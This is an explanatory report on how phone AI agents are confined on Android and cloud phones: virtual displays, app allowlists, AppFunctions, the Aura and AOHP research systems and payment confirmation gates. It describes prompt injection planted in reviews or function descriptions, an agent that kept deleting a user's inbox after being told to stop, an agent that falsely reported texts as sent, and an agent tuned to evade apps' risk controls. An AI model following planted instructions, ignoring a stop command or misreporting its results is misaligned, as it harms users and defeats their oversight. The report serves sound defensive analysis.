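- With no special policy, the agent could open every app except the permission controller.
- Under the relaxed policy, it could open the target apps and any app that has no icon in the phone's launcher.
- Under the strict policy, it could open only the target apps.

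With the first policy, an agent sent to order groceries could open the user's banking app on its virtual display. The relaxed policy may have been meant for helper apps that supply a screen to other apps, such as a sign-in page. It would have allowed many apps the user had never heard of, and Ramin later removed it in *Update ComputerControl Activity policy*. The same change temporarily kept the most permissive policy, with a note to remove it once an older version of the interface was gone.

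Even under the strict policy, an assistant could still add target apps during a session. Google's current requirements narrow this gap by limiting which apps an assistant can ever automate. According to Google's *VirtualDeviceManager*, a reference page for developers, a phone may allow an assistant to automate an app only if the app is on an allowlist and not on a separate denylist, and the user has agreed to let that assistant automate it. Phone makers may make the lists stricter but not looser. The assistant must also be on its own allowlist and currently hold the phone's assistant role.

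These requirements are much stricter than those in the older code, which accepted almost any app with a launcher icon. Google now also requires phones to have settings where the user can manage consent for each target app.

Phones appear to enforce the allowlist. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 apps on the list in the stable version of Android 17 and another 20 in a test version. An app's signing certificate must match the one on the list, so a malicious app can't qualify by copying a real app's name. The Indian delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit worked with Gemini, but Android blocked their competitors Swiggy and Zepto, which were not on the list.

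The allowlist adds protection that the separate display alone does not provide. If the user's banking app is not on the list, a planted instruction cannot get the agent into it through Computer Control, even if the assistant tries to add the app as a target. Apps on the list do not get this protection. They include Microsoft Outlook, although Gemini could not yet automate it directly in November 2026. An agent with access to both an email app and a shopping app could carry information from one to the other.

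The e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server* records a change that moved control of the virtual device from the assistant to the system server, the process that runs many of Android's central services. The assistant kept a small interface for a limited set of operations, such as requesting a screenshot or a tap within its session, but it doesn't manage the display. Android also ensures that only the session's owner can send input to it. The checks in the system server still apply if a malicious instruction misdirects the assistant.

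However, these rules limit only what the assistant does within the session. Li reports in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* that Gemini's virtual window cannot access the rest of the device. But Gemini can also reach some services through Connected Apps, and an assistant may have ordinary permissions, such as access to contacts. The rules on a virtual display would make little difference for an assistant with permissions as broad as Doubao's if it could use those permissions instead.

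### Apps and phones that don't cooperate

Users cannot add Computer Control to an old phone by installing an app. According to Google, the phone has to support the Virtual Device Manager and apps on secondary displays. The phone maker must also preinstall a software library and a system app for Computer Control.

Some apps might not run on the virtual display. aospbooks describes a setting that lets developers declare that a screen must not appear on remote devices. Android then keeps that screen off virtual displays, except those with a special secure status. Developers might be able to use this setting to keep agents out of their apps, although Google's guide to Computer Control doesn't present it as a way to do this. Android may also remove an app from a virtual display when the app shows a screen it has protected from capture.

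An app can also check which display it is on and stop working if it isn't the phone's main one. This would be easier than trying to recognise an agent from its taps, but it would also block people who use the app on a monitor or stream it to a laptop. A bank might accept that drawback, but a grocery shop probably wouldn't.

The user and the agent may also need the same app at the same time. Suppose the user opens the grocery app to check a price while the agent is filling the basket. The code that utzcoz examined can intercept a launch that involves an automated app and show a warning with two buttons: Wait, which cancels the launch, and Stop, which closes the virtual device. The user can keep using other apps during the task, but may have to wait for this one or end the agent's work.

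Locking the phone could also interrupt the agent, because Android normally puts a virtual device to sleep when the phone locks. A long grocery order would then stop partway through. To avoid this, an assistant can request a display that stays unlocked. This lets the agent work unattended, but it also means the lock screen won't stop the agent from using the grocery app, as it would stop a thief.

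A virtual display also uses the phone's memory and battery, because the phone has to run the target app and draw its screen alongside whatever the user has open. Android often suspends or closes background apps to save resources, but it cannot do that to an app the agent is using. On a phone with little memory, Android might have to close the user's other apps sooner, and a long session could make the phone hot. Computer Control allows only one active session, which limits the extra load, but a user who wants groceries and a taxi may have to wait for the agent to finish one task before it starts the other.

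### Several displays at once

The Android Open Harness Project (AOHP), a research version of Android, lets agents use several virtual displays in parallel. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*AOHP*, 2026) designed it partly for tasks that involve a lot of waiting. In one of their test tasks, the agent has to text a colleague to ask which room a meeting is in. While it waits, it changes the start time in the calendar, and when the reply arrives, it adds the room. With separate displays, an agent can leave the messaging app open on one and use the calendar on another, without either app taking over the user's screen.

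Zhao and colleagues gave an agent called OpenClaw the same 30 tasks on AOHP and on ordinary Android. The average completion rate, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, was 75.56% on AOHP and 54.44% on ordinary Android. The 11 tasks that the agent fully completed on both systems took a total of 18.93 minutes on AOHP and 33.94 minutes on ordinary Android.

These results don't show how much the virtual displays helped, because AOHP also gave the agent simplified descriptions of app screens, direct access to files and a way to catch notifications before they disappeared. Zhao and colleagues attribute the time savings mainly to those features. They did not measure how much memory parallel displays use or how much heat they generate, and they leave sharing the phone's resources between the displays and the user's own apps to future work. They also list apps with defences against automation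 as a remaining compatibility problem.

Running tasks in parallel would create another problem if two of them used the same app, because separate displays don't give the app separate accounts. An agent might be reordering the week's groceries on one display while ordering a friend's birthday cake from the same shop on another. Both tasks would probably use the same basket, so if the grocery task checked out first, it could send the cake to the user's address.

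## App functions as a narrower alternative to operating the screen

An agent on a virtual display still works through screens made for people, so inside a target app it can see and press nearly everything the user can. The app's developer can give the agent narrower access by offering a function that does one job, such as repeating the last grocery order. The agent calls the function, the app runs its own code, and the agent gets a result without seeing the app's screen.

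Android's interface for this is AppFunctions, which first appeared in November 2024 in a preview of Android 16. CommonsWare's *App Functions and the Android 16 DP1 Musings* (2024) found its documentation sparse. Google now also calls it Android MCP, after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. MCP tools usually run on a company's servers, whereas app functions run on the phone and can use the data the app already has there.

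### How an agent calls a function

A grocery shop might declare the function below in its Android app. This made-up example follows the pattern in Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, Google's guide for app makers:

```kotlin
/**
 * Repeats the user's most recent grocery order and charges the saved card.
 *
 * @param deliverAfter The earliest acceptable delivery time.
 * @return The total price and the delivery time.
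 */
@AppFunctionDeclaration(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun reorderGroceries(
    deliverAfter: LocalDateTime? = null,
): OrderReceipt
```

The comment at the top describes the function for the agent's model. The code beneath it declares the function's name, its one optional input and its result type. The shop's developers would also have to write the code that finds the old order and places the new one.

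An agent reaches the function in several steps:

1. When the developers build the app, a Google library writes a file that lists the app's functions and their descriptions.
2. Android uses the file to add the functions to an index on the phone.
3. The agent searches the index, and its model chooses a function and fills in the inputs from the user's request.
4. The app runs the function, provided that the agent has the necessary permission and the function is switched on.
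5. The app returns a result or an error.

For the grocery request, the model might leave the delivery time blank and get back a total of £62 and a delivery time of 6 p.m. It could then text the flatmate by passing that time to a messaging app's function. If the shop has no delivery slots left, the grocery function can return an error giving the reason, so the agent doesn't have to spot a failure message on a screen.

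Functions can also return photos and documents. The Android Developers site describes how an app can give the caller temporary access to a particular item. Samsung's Gallery app works with Gemini through AppFunctions. According to Google, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini shows the photos the app returns.

Developers can switch off individual functions, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*. On Android 17, an app can also register functions while it is running and withdraw them later. For example, the grocery app could withdraw `reorderGroceries` when the user logs out.

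Apple has offered a similar mechanism, App Intents, since iOS 16, according to Tiny Core Studios (2026), a small app developer. As with AppFunctions, the developer declares an action, its inputs and the code that carries it out. But ArcTouch (2026), a company that builds apps for clients, describes the schemas that Siri uses as rigid, whereas Android developers can write their own names and descriptions. Fixed schemas should make agents easier to restrict. If every messaging app described sending a message with the same fields, one rule about recipients could cover them all. But an app may also do things that fit none of the schemas.

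### Which powers disappear

The table compares what an agent could do in the grocery app by each method.

| | Operating the screen | Calling `reorderGroceries` |
|---|---|---|
| Past orders | Read all of them | Read none of them |
| Delivery address | Read or change it | Use the saved address |
| Payment card | Choose any saved card | Use the default card |
| Basket | Add any product | Repeat the latest order |
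| Chat with the shop | Read and send messages | No access |
| Spending | Place any order | Repeat the same order, perhaps more than once |

A function that only reorders last week's groceries also protects the agent from some attacks. The agent doesn't have to open product pages, so it won't read an instruction planted in a review. If it picks up a malicious instruction elsewhere, the most harm it can do through this function is to repeat the order.

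Function calls are also easier than taps to check against rules like AgentSentry's, because each call has a name and inputs that software can read.

Some functions are much broader, however. One of Google's examples searches the user's email for any term and returns matching summaries. An agent given this function to find Lisa's noodle recipe could also search for password resets, and the emails it finds could contain planted instructions. A function that sends any text to any contact would let the agent message the user's boss as well as the flatmate. The agent's authority therefore depends on what each developer allows a function to do.

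A function can also be too narrow to do what the user wants. If `reorderGroceries` repeats the latest order and the user bought a birthday cake from the same shop yesterday, it would order a second cake instead of last week's groceries. An agent that could see the order history would be more likely to choose the right order.

App functions remove the powers in the table only if the agent can't switch to the screen. Suppose Gemini has access to both `reorderGroceries` and Computer Control. A malicious instruction to change the delivery address would fail through the function but might succeed through the app's screen. Gemini uses a separate integration instead of screen automation for Connected Apps, which would prevent this attack if Google applies the same rule to every app that offers functions.

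### Who can use AppFunctions

Any app can call its own functions, but an agent needs the privileged EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find and call functions in other apps. According to Android Developers, Android grants this permission only to authorised system assistants. Agents from independent companies therefore can't call the grocery function, just as they can't use Computer Control.

Version 37.2 of Android's interfaces gives users some control over the assistant's access to individual apps. By default, Android gives the assistant "always allow" access to an app's functions when the user installs the app, unless the app's developer has opted in to the new controls. The user can restrict or block this access in the settings. According to Android Developers, a future release will ignore the developer's choice, so the new controls may then apply to every app.

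Google has opened AppFunctions to developers slowly. In February 2026, Gemini could use functions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several makers. In May, Google engineer Shi (2026) described AppFunctions as an experimental preview. An earlier version of Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* described the Gemini integration as limited to trusted testers.

*Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) announced a platform on 28 October for developers to connect their apps to Gemini and Google Search. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that the preview is open only to US developers, who must join a waiting list. Until a developer's integration goes live, only chosen testers can use its functions through Gemini. A British grocery shop can write and test `reorderGroceries` now, but would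 have to wait to offer it to Gemini users. Google counts more than 50 connected apps across Gemini and Search, but that isn't a count of apps that offer functions on the phone.

### How Aura divides an agent's work

Aura, the design by Zou and colleagues, replaces screen operation with structured requests between agents. A system agent interprets the user's request and plans the steps but can't operate apps directly. App agents carry out the steps, each in its own sandbox, and receive only the details they need. Some are simple functions, while others have their own language model and can work through several steps. All messages between the system agent and the app agents go through the Agent Kernel, a security component separate from Android's kernel.

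For the grocery request, the system agent would ask the shop's app agent to repeat the order and return the delivery time. It would then give that time and the flatmate's name to the messaging app's agent. The shop's agent would not need the flatmate's name, and the system agent would not need to see the user's other orders.

The phone verifies the Agent Kernel's code at startup with keys built into the hardware. If someone has tampered with the code, the Agent Kernel doesn't load and agents can't operate. Once running, the Agent Kernel checks each agent's signed identity against the operating system's record of which process is making the request. This addresses a weakness that Zou and colleagues found in Doubao's agent, which opened counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail because it identified apps by superficial details such as their names and icons. The Agent Kernel also enforces Aura's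 permission limits and checks sensitive actions.

The Agent Kernel's defence against prompt injection is less certain. It puts labels around text from apps and instructs the system agent's model to treat anything inside them as data. The labels make the source clear, but the model can still follow instructions in the labelled text.

Keeping app content away from the system agent creates another problem, which Zou and colleagues call contextual blindness. Suppose a user asks the system agent to add an approving comment to someone's latest post, and the post contains hate speech. The system agent receives only the request to post a comment. Aura relies on the social media app's agent to read the post and refuse, so the outcome depends on how carefully the app's developers built that agent.

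### Testing Aura against Doubao

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of the Doubao Mobile Assistant on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents. Thirty-five tasks were routine, such as setting an alarm, and in the other 45 the agent could do something harmful. The times are averages for the routine tasks.

| | Routine tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Average time |
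|---|---|---|---|
| Aura | 33 of 35 | 2 of 45 | About 69 seconds |
| Doubao Standard | 26 of 35 | 19 of 45 | About 441 seconds |
| Doubao Pro | 27 of 35 | 18 of 45 | About 513 seconds |

Some of Doubao's failures came from relying on the screen. In one Bluetooth task, the agent got stuck waiting for a constantly refreshing list of devices to settle. On a phone without a SIM card, both versions reported sending a text message although the screen showed that it had failed, whereas an app function could have returned a clear error.

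Clear results don't prevent every mistake. Aura failed one routine task because its model misread a success signal and kept calling the same function until the test timed out after 800 seconds. The same mistake with `reorderGroceries` could result in buying the same groceries several times. In Aura's other failure, the model that checks sensitive actions blocked a harmless one.

The comparison doesn't show how much Aura's architecture contributed to its results. Zou and colleagues ran Aura on a simulated phone with mock interfaces, so every app it used had the functions Aura needed. Aura also used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, which they chose mainly for its speed. A fairer test would give one model the same tasks twice, once through screens and once through functions.

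Zou and colleagues argue that the screen is the main bottleneck, because Doubao Pro did little better than Doubao Standard despite its heavier reasoning. But the two versions differed by only one completed task, and neither used functions. The case that functions are faster is stronger, since Doubao has to upload and interpret a screenshot at each step, but the faster model and the mock interfaces may account for part of the speed gap.

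The safety results are weaker evidence for app functions. Only 10 of the 45 harmful tasks involved indirect prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all 10, so Aura could not have done better on them. Ten tasks are also too few to show that an agent is safe, because an agent that followed 15% of planted instructions would still resist all ten about one time in five.

Most of the other harmful tasks tested whether the agent would refuse an unethical request or protect private information. Doubao Standard failed 9 of the 15 tasks on ethics and 7 of the 13 on private information, while Doubao Pro failed 10 on ethics and 5 on private information. Aura's advantage on these tasks may come largely from its extra language-model checks, which a developer could also add to a screen-based agent.

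One of these checks stopped a passcode from leaking. A user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained the passcode and a note not to include it in the message. Doubao forwarded the passcode, but Aura's checking model detected the note and blocked the message. Aura succeeded by following an instruction in a memo, which is also what an attacker wants an agent to do, so its model had to determine that this instruction was legitimate.

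### What AOHP adds

Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the same agent with and without AOHP, the research version of Android. AOHP gives an agent four ways to use a service: function calls, text commands, a simplified description of the screen, and the screen itself. The agent can choose a more compact method where one exists and otherwise fall back to the screen.

AOHP also keeps a description of each service, including its inputs, outputs and side effects, and uses these descriptions to decide which actions need approval. An agent could search several shops for a product without asking, but would need the user's confirmation to buy it.

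Average completion rose from 54.44% to 75.56%, and the number of fully completed tasks rose from 13 to 20. On the 11 tasks that the agent completed on both systems, it used 51.55% fewer tokens, the units of text a language model processes, on AOHP (3.4 million instead of 7.1 million). It also made 143 requests to its model instead of 273. Each request includes a record of earlier steps, so an agent that takes fewer steps also sends shorter requests.

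Function calls can explain only part of this improvement, since the agent also had AOHP's other tools. Zhao and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and some favoured those tools, such as moving a file between folders or calculating a statistic from a data file. They didn't test function calls alone, so the results are better evidence for giving agents a mixture of tools than for AppFunctions in particular.

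### Why agents still operate the screen

Google developed screen automation partly because many tasks in apps have no dedicated integration. Someone has to write, test and maintain each function, and a small grocery shop may see little reason to do so until enough customers use agents. AppFunctions also requires Android 16 or later.

Larger companies may withhold functions for commercial reasons. A shop may worry about losing advertising revenue, or that a function that returns prices would make it easy for agents to compare it with its competitors. Companies could also choose functions that serve their own interests. A subscription service might offer a function for signing up but none for cancelling, so the user would need a screen-based agent to cancel.

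Zou and colleagues hope that apps will compete to fulfil agents' requests instead of competing for users' attention. That would suit a new grocery shop looking for customers, but a dominant app has less to gain from making its competitors easier to use.

Google's Apps Experience Program gives developers a financial incentive to offer app functions. In Android Developers' *AEP guideline*, Google asks apps in categories such as shopping, food and messaging to offer them. Developers who meet the programme's guidelines qualify for special rates, according to Android Developers' *AEP guidelines overview*. PPC Land reports that the programme's fees on one-off purchases are 15% for new installs and 20% for existing ones, compared with 20% and 25% outside it. Functions are optional for now, and the requirement takes effect on 1 March 2027, according to Android Developers' *AEP Guidelines Planner*.

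This incentive may not produce many useful functions. An app needs to support only one relevant use, so a shop could offer product search and leave out reordering. Google Play also generally charges its fees on digital goods, so a discount is worth little to a company that sells groceries. Screen automation may be a stronger incentive. If agents will use the shop's app anyway, its developers may prefer to offer functions so they can choose what the agents can do.

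Even when developers offer functions, they may describe them wrongly. Suppose the shop's description says that `reorderGroceries` only fills the basket, but the function also charges the card. An agent might call it when the user only wants to check the price. This could happen innocently if the developers changed the code and forgot to update the description. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that AOHP depends on accurate descriptions and side-effect labels.

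A malicious developer could also use the description for prompt injection, perhaps by instructing the agent's model to call the function before every payment. The operating system can reduce this risk by checking what a function does as well as how its developer describes it. Aura, for instance, pauses calls to Android's payment interfaces regardless of the description. But a charge to a card saved with the grocery shop takes place on the shop's server, so the phone may detect only a request to the shop's usual web address.

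## Running the agent on a phone in the cloud

A cloud phone is a phone operating system running on a remote server. If the agent reorders the groceries there, the user's own phone only has to show a video of the remote screen, and the agent cannot directly access the messages, photos and banking app on the handset. However, someone has to sign in to the grocery account on the server, and the companies that run the server may then be able to use that account.

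### From the Rabbit R1 to cloud phones

The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld assistant that went on sale in 2024, had the same weakness. Rabbit's servers used the websites of services such as Spotify and Uber, so the device didn't need their apps. To connect an account, the user logged in through a web page that showed a browser running on Rabbit's servers. Rabbit said it did not store passwords, but it had to keep the logged-in sessions so that the R1 could order a taxi later.

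In June 2024, Rabbitude, a group studying the device's software, reported that secret keys written into Rabbit's code gave access to every response any R1 had ever given. Rabbit said it knew of no leak of customer data. Users could not have fixed this themselves because the keys belonged to the company.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu launched its agent AutoGLM 2.0 on 20 August 2025, as Xu reported in *China’s Zhipu Unveils World’s First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants* (2025). The developers write in their history of AutoGLM that they didn't want it to operate recklessly on a user's real phone or personal WeChat account. They moved it to a cloud phone, where people can replay, audit and interrupt its actions. Science and Technology Daily (2025) reports that users can also play a game on their own phone while the agent works, but lists account security among the remaining problems.

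Several large Chinese companies rent out cloud phones, including Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu (under the name Red Finger) and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcengine or Volcano Engine). Alibaba also runs Wuying AgentBay, a platform that gives agents temporary computers and phones.

### The life of a session

A start-up might run its shopping agent on phones rented from a cloud provider. When a user asks the agent to reorder last week's groceries, the start-up's program requests a phone, and the provider starts a copy of Android from a stored image. Alibaba's cloud phones run on servers with Arm processors, the type used in most handsets, according to Alibaba Cloud's *What is Cloud Phone?* (2026). AgentBay can create or delete a phone in seconds, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Mobile Use* (2026).

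The phone then needs the grocery app. The start-up can include it in the image, or the agent can download it. Volcengine's *ListAgentRunCurrentStep* (2025), a reference page for developers, gives a sample result in which an agent downloaded, installed and opened an app, then stopped at the login page. An agent ordering groceries would have to stop there too, because a new phone isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts.

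After the user signs in, the agent works through the usual loop of screenshots and taps, and the user can watch on a separate video stream. Tencent Cloud's *手机操作* (2026), a guide to operating a similar remote phone, describes a program that controls the phone through Appium, an app-testing tool, while another address shows the screen. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Service support* (2025), the user and the agent can take turns on AgentBay, so the user can correct the basket and then hand back control.

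Streaming adds a delay. Huawei Cloud's *Product Advantages* claims a processing latency of less than 100 milliseconds, but that figure may not include delays on the user's own connection. A slow connection would annoy someone typing a password. It would affect the agent less, because the agent's screenshots don't have to pass through the handset and its model usually takes much longer than 100 milliseconds to choose a tap.

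The session ends when the program deletes it or a time limit runs out, which is 600 seconds in Tencent's example. Losing the connection to the handset doesn't necessarily end the task. MobileClaw, Alibaba's agent system for cloud phones, keeps working when the user's device is disconnected, according to Alibaba Cloud's *What is Cloud Phone MobileClaw?* (2026). A user who regrets an order therefore can't stop it by switching off the handset.

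### Disposable and persistent phones

Alibaba Cloud's *Core Concepts* (2026) says that all data in an AgentBay session is lost when the session ends, unless the developer has set up a "context", a store of files that AgentBay can attach to later sessions. Alibaba says AgentBay can also save user profiles and cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a logged-in browser.

A disposable phone suits a task that needs no account, such as comparing prices. For the grocery order, the user would have to sign in again every week, but the agent would lose access after each order, and any malicious app would be deleted along with the phone.

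A persistent phone can stay signed in, so the agent can reorder without the user's help. Some tasks depend on this. In one of Alibaba's examples for MobileClaw, the agent logs on to a business system at 9 a.m. every day and sends a screenshot of the sales figures to a group chat. If nobody types the password each time, the phone has to store it or stay signed in. Either way, the agent has access all day, even though the job may take only a minute.

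Disposable phones are also cheap for occasional use. On Alibaba's price list from March 2026, the smallest phone costs about 4.6 US cents an hour or $9.91 a month in mainland China, and 7.1 cents or $15.35 in Hong Kong and other regions. Paying by the month is cheaper only above about 217 hours of use, or roughly seven hours a day. An hour of grocery shopping a week would cost about 20 cents a month in mainland China, but AI models and some network services cost extra.

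### Signing in on the remote phone

Taking over the remote screen to type the grocery password is safer than typing it into the chat with the agent, which would send it to the model and perhaps to the start-up's records. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, records that AutoGLM's users can take over in this way on its cloud computer. This keeps the password out of the conversation, and out of the agent's screenshots if the agent pauses, but the remote machine still receives the full password.

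Alibaba says that passwords stay in MobileClaw's cloud environment and that the user's device receives only encrypted video. This helps a company that doesn't want its data on employees' phones, but it does less for someone ordering groceries, who may worry more about the password reaching the cloud at all.

After the login, the shop's server gives the app a session token, a secret string that the app usually sends with later requests instead of the password. Anyone who copies the token can often use the account until the token expires or the shop cancels it. Erasing the cloud phone destroys its copy, but the shop may still accept other copies, so signing out in the app before erasing the phone is safer.

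Many apps also text the user a one-time code to sign in, an option offered by Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers. The text goes to the handset with the user's SIM card. An agent with accessibility access on that handset could read the code from a notification, but an agent on a cloud phone needs the user to copy it over. If the cloud agent followed a malicious instruction to log in to the user's bank, the missing code could stop the login.

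This protection depends on the user recognising a suspicious request. Someone who gives the agent a code for the grocery shop every week may not notice when a texted code is from the bank instead. The code also gives no further protection once a persistent phone is logged in.

Face checks are another obstacle, since the cloud phone has no camera pointing at the user. Volcengine's guide to Mobile Use, an agent that runs on its cloud phones, includes an optional step in which the user scans a code with a physical phone to complete the check.

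### How the boundary differs from a virtual display

A virtual display leaves the agent with the handset's own apps and accounts, but a cloud phone separates much more.

| | Virtual display on the handset | Cloud phone |
|---|---|---|
| Other apps and accounts | Already there, so Android has to block them | Absent unless someone adds them |
| Files and photos | Available to apps with permission | Absent unless someone transfers them |
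| Camera and location | The handset's own, if allowed | Simulated or supplied from outside |
| Login codes sent by text | Arrive on the same phone | Arrive on a different phone |
| Grocery account | Available through the app | Available through the app |
| Control of the machine | The user | The start-up and the cloud provider |

As with a separate user profile, a planted instruction can't get the agent into the user's bank account if nobody has signed in to that account on the cloud phone. The agent could still misuse the grocery account.

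App functions could reduce the agent's access within that account, but they require Android 16. Alibaba's standard cloud phones run Android 12, and the newest public system image that Volcengine lists is for Android 15. For now, agents on these phones generally have to operate apps through the screen.

The separation also weakens as a task involves more apps. To text the flatmate the delivery time, the agent would need the user's messaging account on the cloud phone. The start-up could avoid this by sending the time back to the handset and letting the user text it. If the user instead signs in to every app for convenience, many of the accounts on the handset will also be on a machine that other companies control.

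Connections between the two phones can also weaken the separation. AgentBay's streaming system can let the remote machine sense and control devices on the user's side. Alibaba Cloud says an administrator of its cloud phones can allow copied text to pass in one direction, in both directions or not at all. With two-way copying, a password the user copied on the handset for another purpose might reach the cloud phone.

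Alibaba also lets MobileClaw's customers restrict which apps an agent can install and which network addresses it can reach. If the phone can reach only the grocery shop, an agent misled by an attacker can't send the order history to the attacker's website. The start-up has to set up this restriction correctly for it to work.

### Technical protections and promises

The cloud provider has to isolate its customers' phones from one another. Alibaba says AgentBay gives each user a completely isolated virtual machine, while each MobileClaw instance has its own container. Containers, unlike virtual machines, normally share a kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a malicious app on one phone reach another customer's phone. Alibaba says MobileClaw's underlying system uses both virtual machines and containers, which may protect it better than containers alone. Users still have to trust Alibaba's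 account of these technical barriers.

Here, though, the provider's customer is the start-up, which also has to keep its own users apart. On AgentBay, developers retrieve a stored context by its name. If a developer used the same name for everyone, one user's phone could load another user's saved files. The start-up identifies itself with a secret key, and a program with that key can list the start-up's available contexts, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Context*. A leaked key could therefore expose many users at once, which Rabbitude said had happened with Rabbit's keys.

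The start-up's staff may have considerable access too. An administrator can send a command to up to 50 of Alibaba's cloud phones in one request, according to Alibaba Cloud. An older version of Volcengine's interface allows up to 100, according to Volcengine's *RunCommand*. Volcengine also lists tools for taking screenshots, recording the screen and downloading files from a phone. Companies need such tools to install updates and fix faults, but someone who can record the screen can see the user's past orders without the user's password.

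Recordings help a company investigate a mistaken order, which is one reason AutoGLM's developers value being able to replay actions. Recordings also create another copy of whatever the user and the agent saw. AgentBay offers session recording, and Alibaba Cloud charges for storing the recordings, so deleting the cloud phone may not delete everything that appeared on its screen.

An operator with enough control over the cloud phone could read the grocery app's data even if it is stored and sent in encrypted form, because the running phone has to decrypt the data to use it. Encrypting the video stream protects against someone listening in on the network, and encrypting storage protects against someone stealing a disk.

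Alibaba says that AgentBay resets the environment after each session and retains no data unless the user explicitly authorises it, but users can't inspect the server to confirm the reset. Saved data may also need to be deleted separately. Volcengine has separate operations for deleting a phone, clearing user data and deleting backup data, so a start-up that deletes the phone but not the backup may still have the user's grocery login.

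The user may not know which country the phone is in. Alibaba's customers choose a region (a physical data centre) when they rent a phone. If a start-up in London rents phones in mainland China, its users' grocery accounts will be open on machines there, where Chinese law also applies. Volcengine's *数据保护协议* (2021), its data protection agreement, sets out duties for handling customers' data. A contract like this may help a customer claim compensation after a leak, but it can't stop an employee from opening a file. The start-up's users may have no contract with the cloud provider, so they would have to rely on the start-up's promises.

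A company can avoid relying on an outside operator by running the agent itself. Zhipu released AutoGLM's models and code in December 2025 for use on customers' own machines or in the cloud, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI open sources AutoGLM, an AI agent model* (2025). The developers wrote of chats, payments and photos, "We do not want, nor should we have, these things in our hands." Few ordinary users can run their own server, and those who connect AutoGLM to their own handset instead lose the separation that a cloud phone provides.

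### Why apps may reject a cloud phone

A bank or shop may use device attestation to get proof that its app is running on a genuine phone with unmodified software. In Android's hardware-based version, the app's server sends the phone a random number. A protected part of the phone's hardware signs a statement that describes the software that started the phone and includes the number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old statement. The server checks that the signature traces back to a trusted certificate.

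An ordinary cloud server has no signing key from a phone maker, so a virtual phone running on it can't pass this test, however closely it resembles a handset. An agent on a local virtual display can pass because it uses a genuine phone. A cloud provider could also pass by renting out real handsets in a data centre, since attestation shows only that the device is genuine, not who is controlling it.

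App developers have good reason not to rely on what a phone reports about itself without such proof. Volcengine lets customers change a cloud phone's system properties, as described in *UpdatePodProperty*, and choose from a library of phone models. This is useful for testing an app on many devices, but a fraudster could use it to make one server look like a hundred phones.

The cloud phone's location can also raise suspicion. If the user's account has only ever been used in Manchester, a login from a data centre in Hong Kong looks much like theft. The shop might ask for another code, refuse the payment or lock the account.

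Some of the suspicion comes from how people use cloud phones. ARMCloud's *Product Overview* advertises them for running social media accounts in bulk and simulating the networks of different countries. Huawei Cloud's *Constraints* (2025) forbids using the KooPhone service for click farming, which means generating fake clicks or engagement. A legitimate shopping agent may share a network with accounts used only to post fake likes.

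Alibaba promotes MobileClaw partly for managing social media accounts. It says the agent imitates human pacing and response times, which helps it avoid apps' risk controls. On the same page, it warns that uses such as bulk registration and flash sales are likely to break an app's terms and may get accounts suspended. This is difficult for honest developers because apps may block an agent that behaves openly, but disguising the agent gives apps a better reason to ban the user.

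It is unclear how often apps reject cloud phones, and the rate probably varies a lot between grocery apps and banking apps. A user could protect their main grocery account from a ban or a leaked token by giving the agent a separate account with a prepaid card, if the shop allows it. But the new account wouldn't contain last week's order, so the user would have to build the first basket from scratch.

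## Confirmation before payments, messages and other consequential actions

An agent with access to the grocery account can spend the user's money, whether the app runs on the handset or on a server. A confirmation gate is a point at which the agent must stop until the user approves an action, such as paying, sending a message or deleting a file. For the grocery order, a complete gate would work like this:

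1. The system detects that the agent's next tap will place an order.
2. It stops the agent before the tap.
3. It shows the user the basket, the £62 total, the delivery address and the card.
4. The user approves or refuses.
5. If the user approves, the system places exactly that order. If the total has risen to £75 in the meantime, it asks again.

### Who can stop the agent

Several parts of the system could act as the gate, and each has different information.

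| | What it can detect | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | Whatever it recognises on the screen | Its own next action |
| The rest of the assistant | Actions that match its checks | Anything it would pass to Android |
| Android | The app, the position of a tap, and requests to the system | Taps and system requests |
| The grocery app | What each of its buttons does | Its own orders |
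| The payment provider | The amount and the shop | The payment |

The easiest way for a developer to require confirmation is to tell the model to ask first, but this is also the weakest way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

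A confirmation step run by the app or the payment provider works even if the agent misbehaves. Alipay's *my.verifyPaymentPin* describes a popup in which the user enters a payment PIN. Tencent Cloud offers a stricter check for transfers, account deletions and password changes. The company's server holds the action, sends a request to a separate app, and proceeds only after the user approves it there with a palm print. A misdirected shopping agent can't supply a palm print, although it could enter a PIN that it had seen.

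Many purchases don't trigger an identity check. Alipay+'s *(Conditional) Conduct risk control* treats these checks as optional for automatic debits, and the shop starts one only when it detects a risk. A £62 order to the usual address probably looks normal, even if the agent filled the basket with the wrong food. The payment provider may not know what is in the basket, in which case it can't point out the mistake.

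### Gemini's handover at checkout

Gemini leaves the last step of a purchase to the user. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) shows a notification that an order is ready, with a button that opens DoorDash, a food delivery app. 9to5Google reports that the user then has to tap the app's own buy or order button. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, found that purchases still worked this way in late November. For ride bookings, Gemini enters the destination and chooses the type of car, and the user confirms the ride.

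With this handover, the user can see the shop's checkout page instead of relying on Gemini's summary, and the order they see is the one they place. According to *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Singh's test, Gemini once added an entire old order when Singh only wanted the coffee again, and it also chose some wrong groceries. A user who reads the basket can catch both errors before paying.

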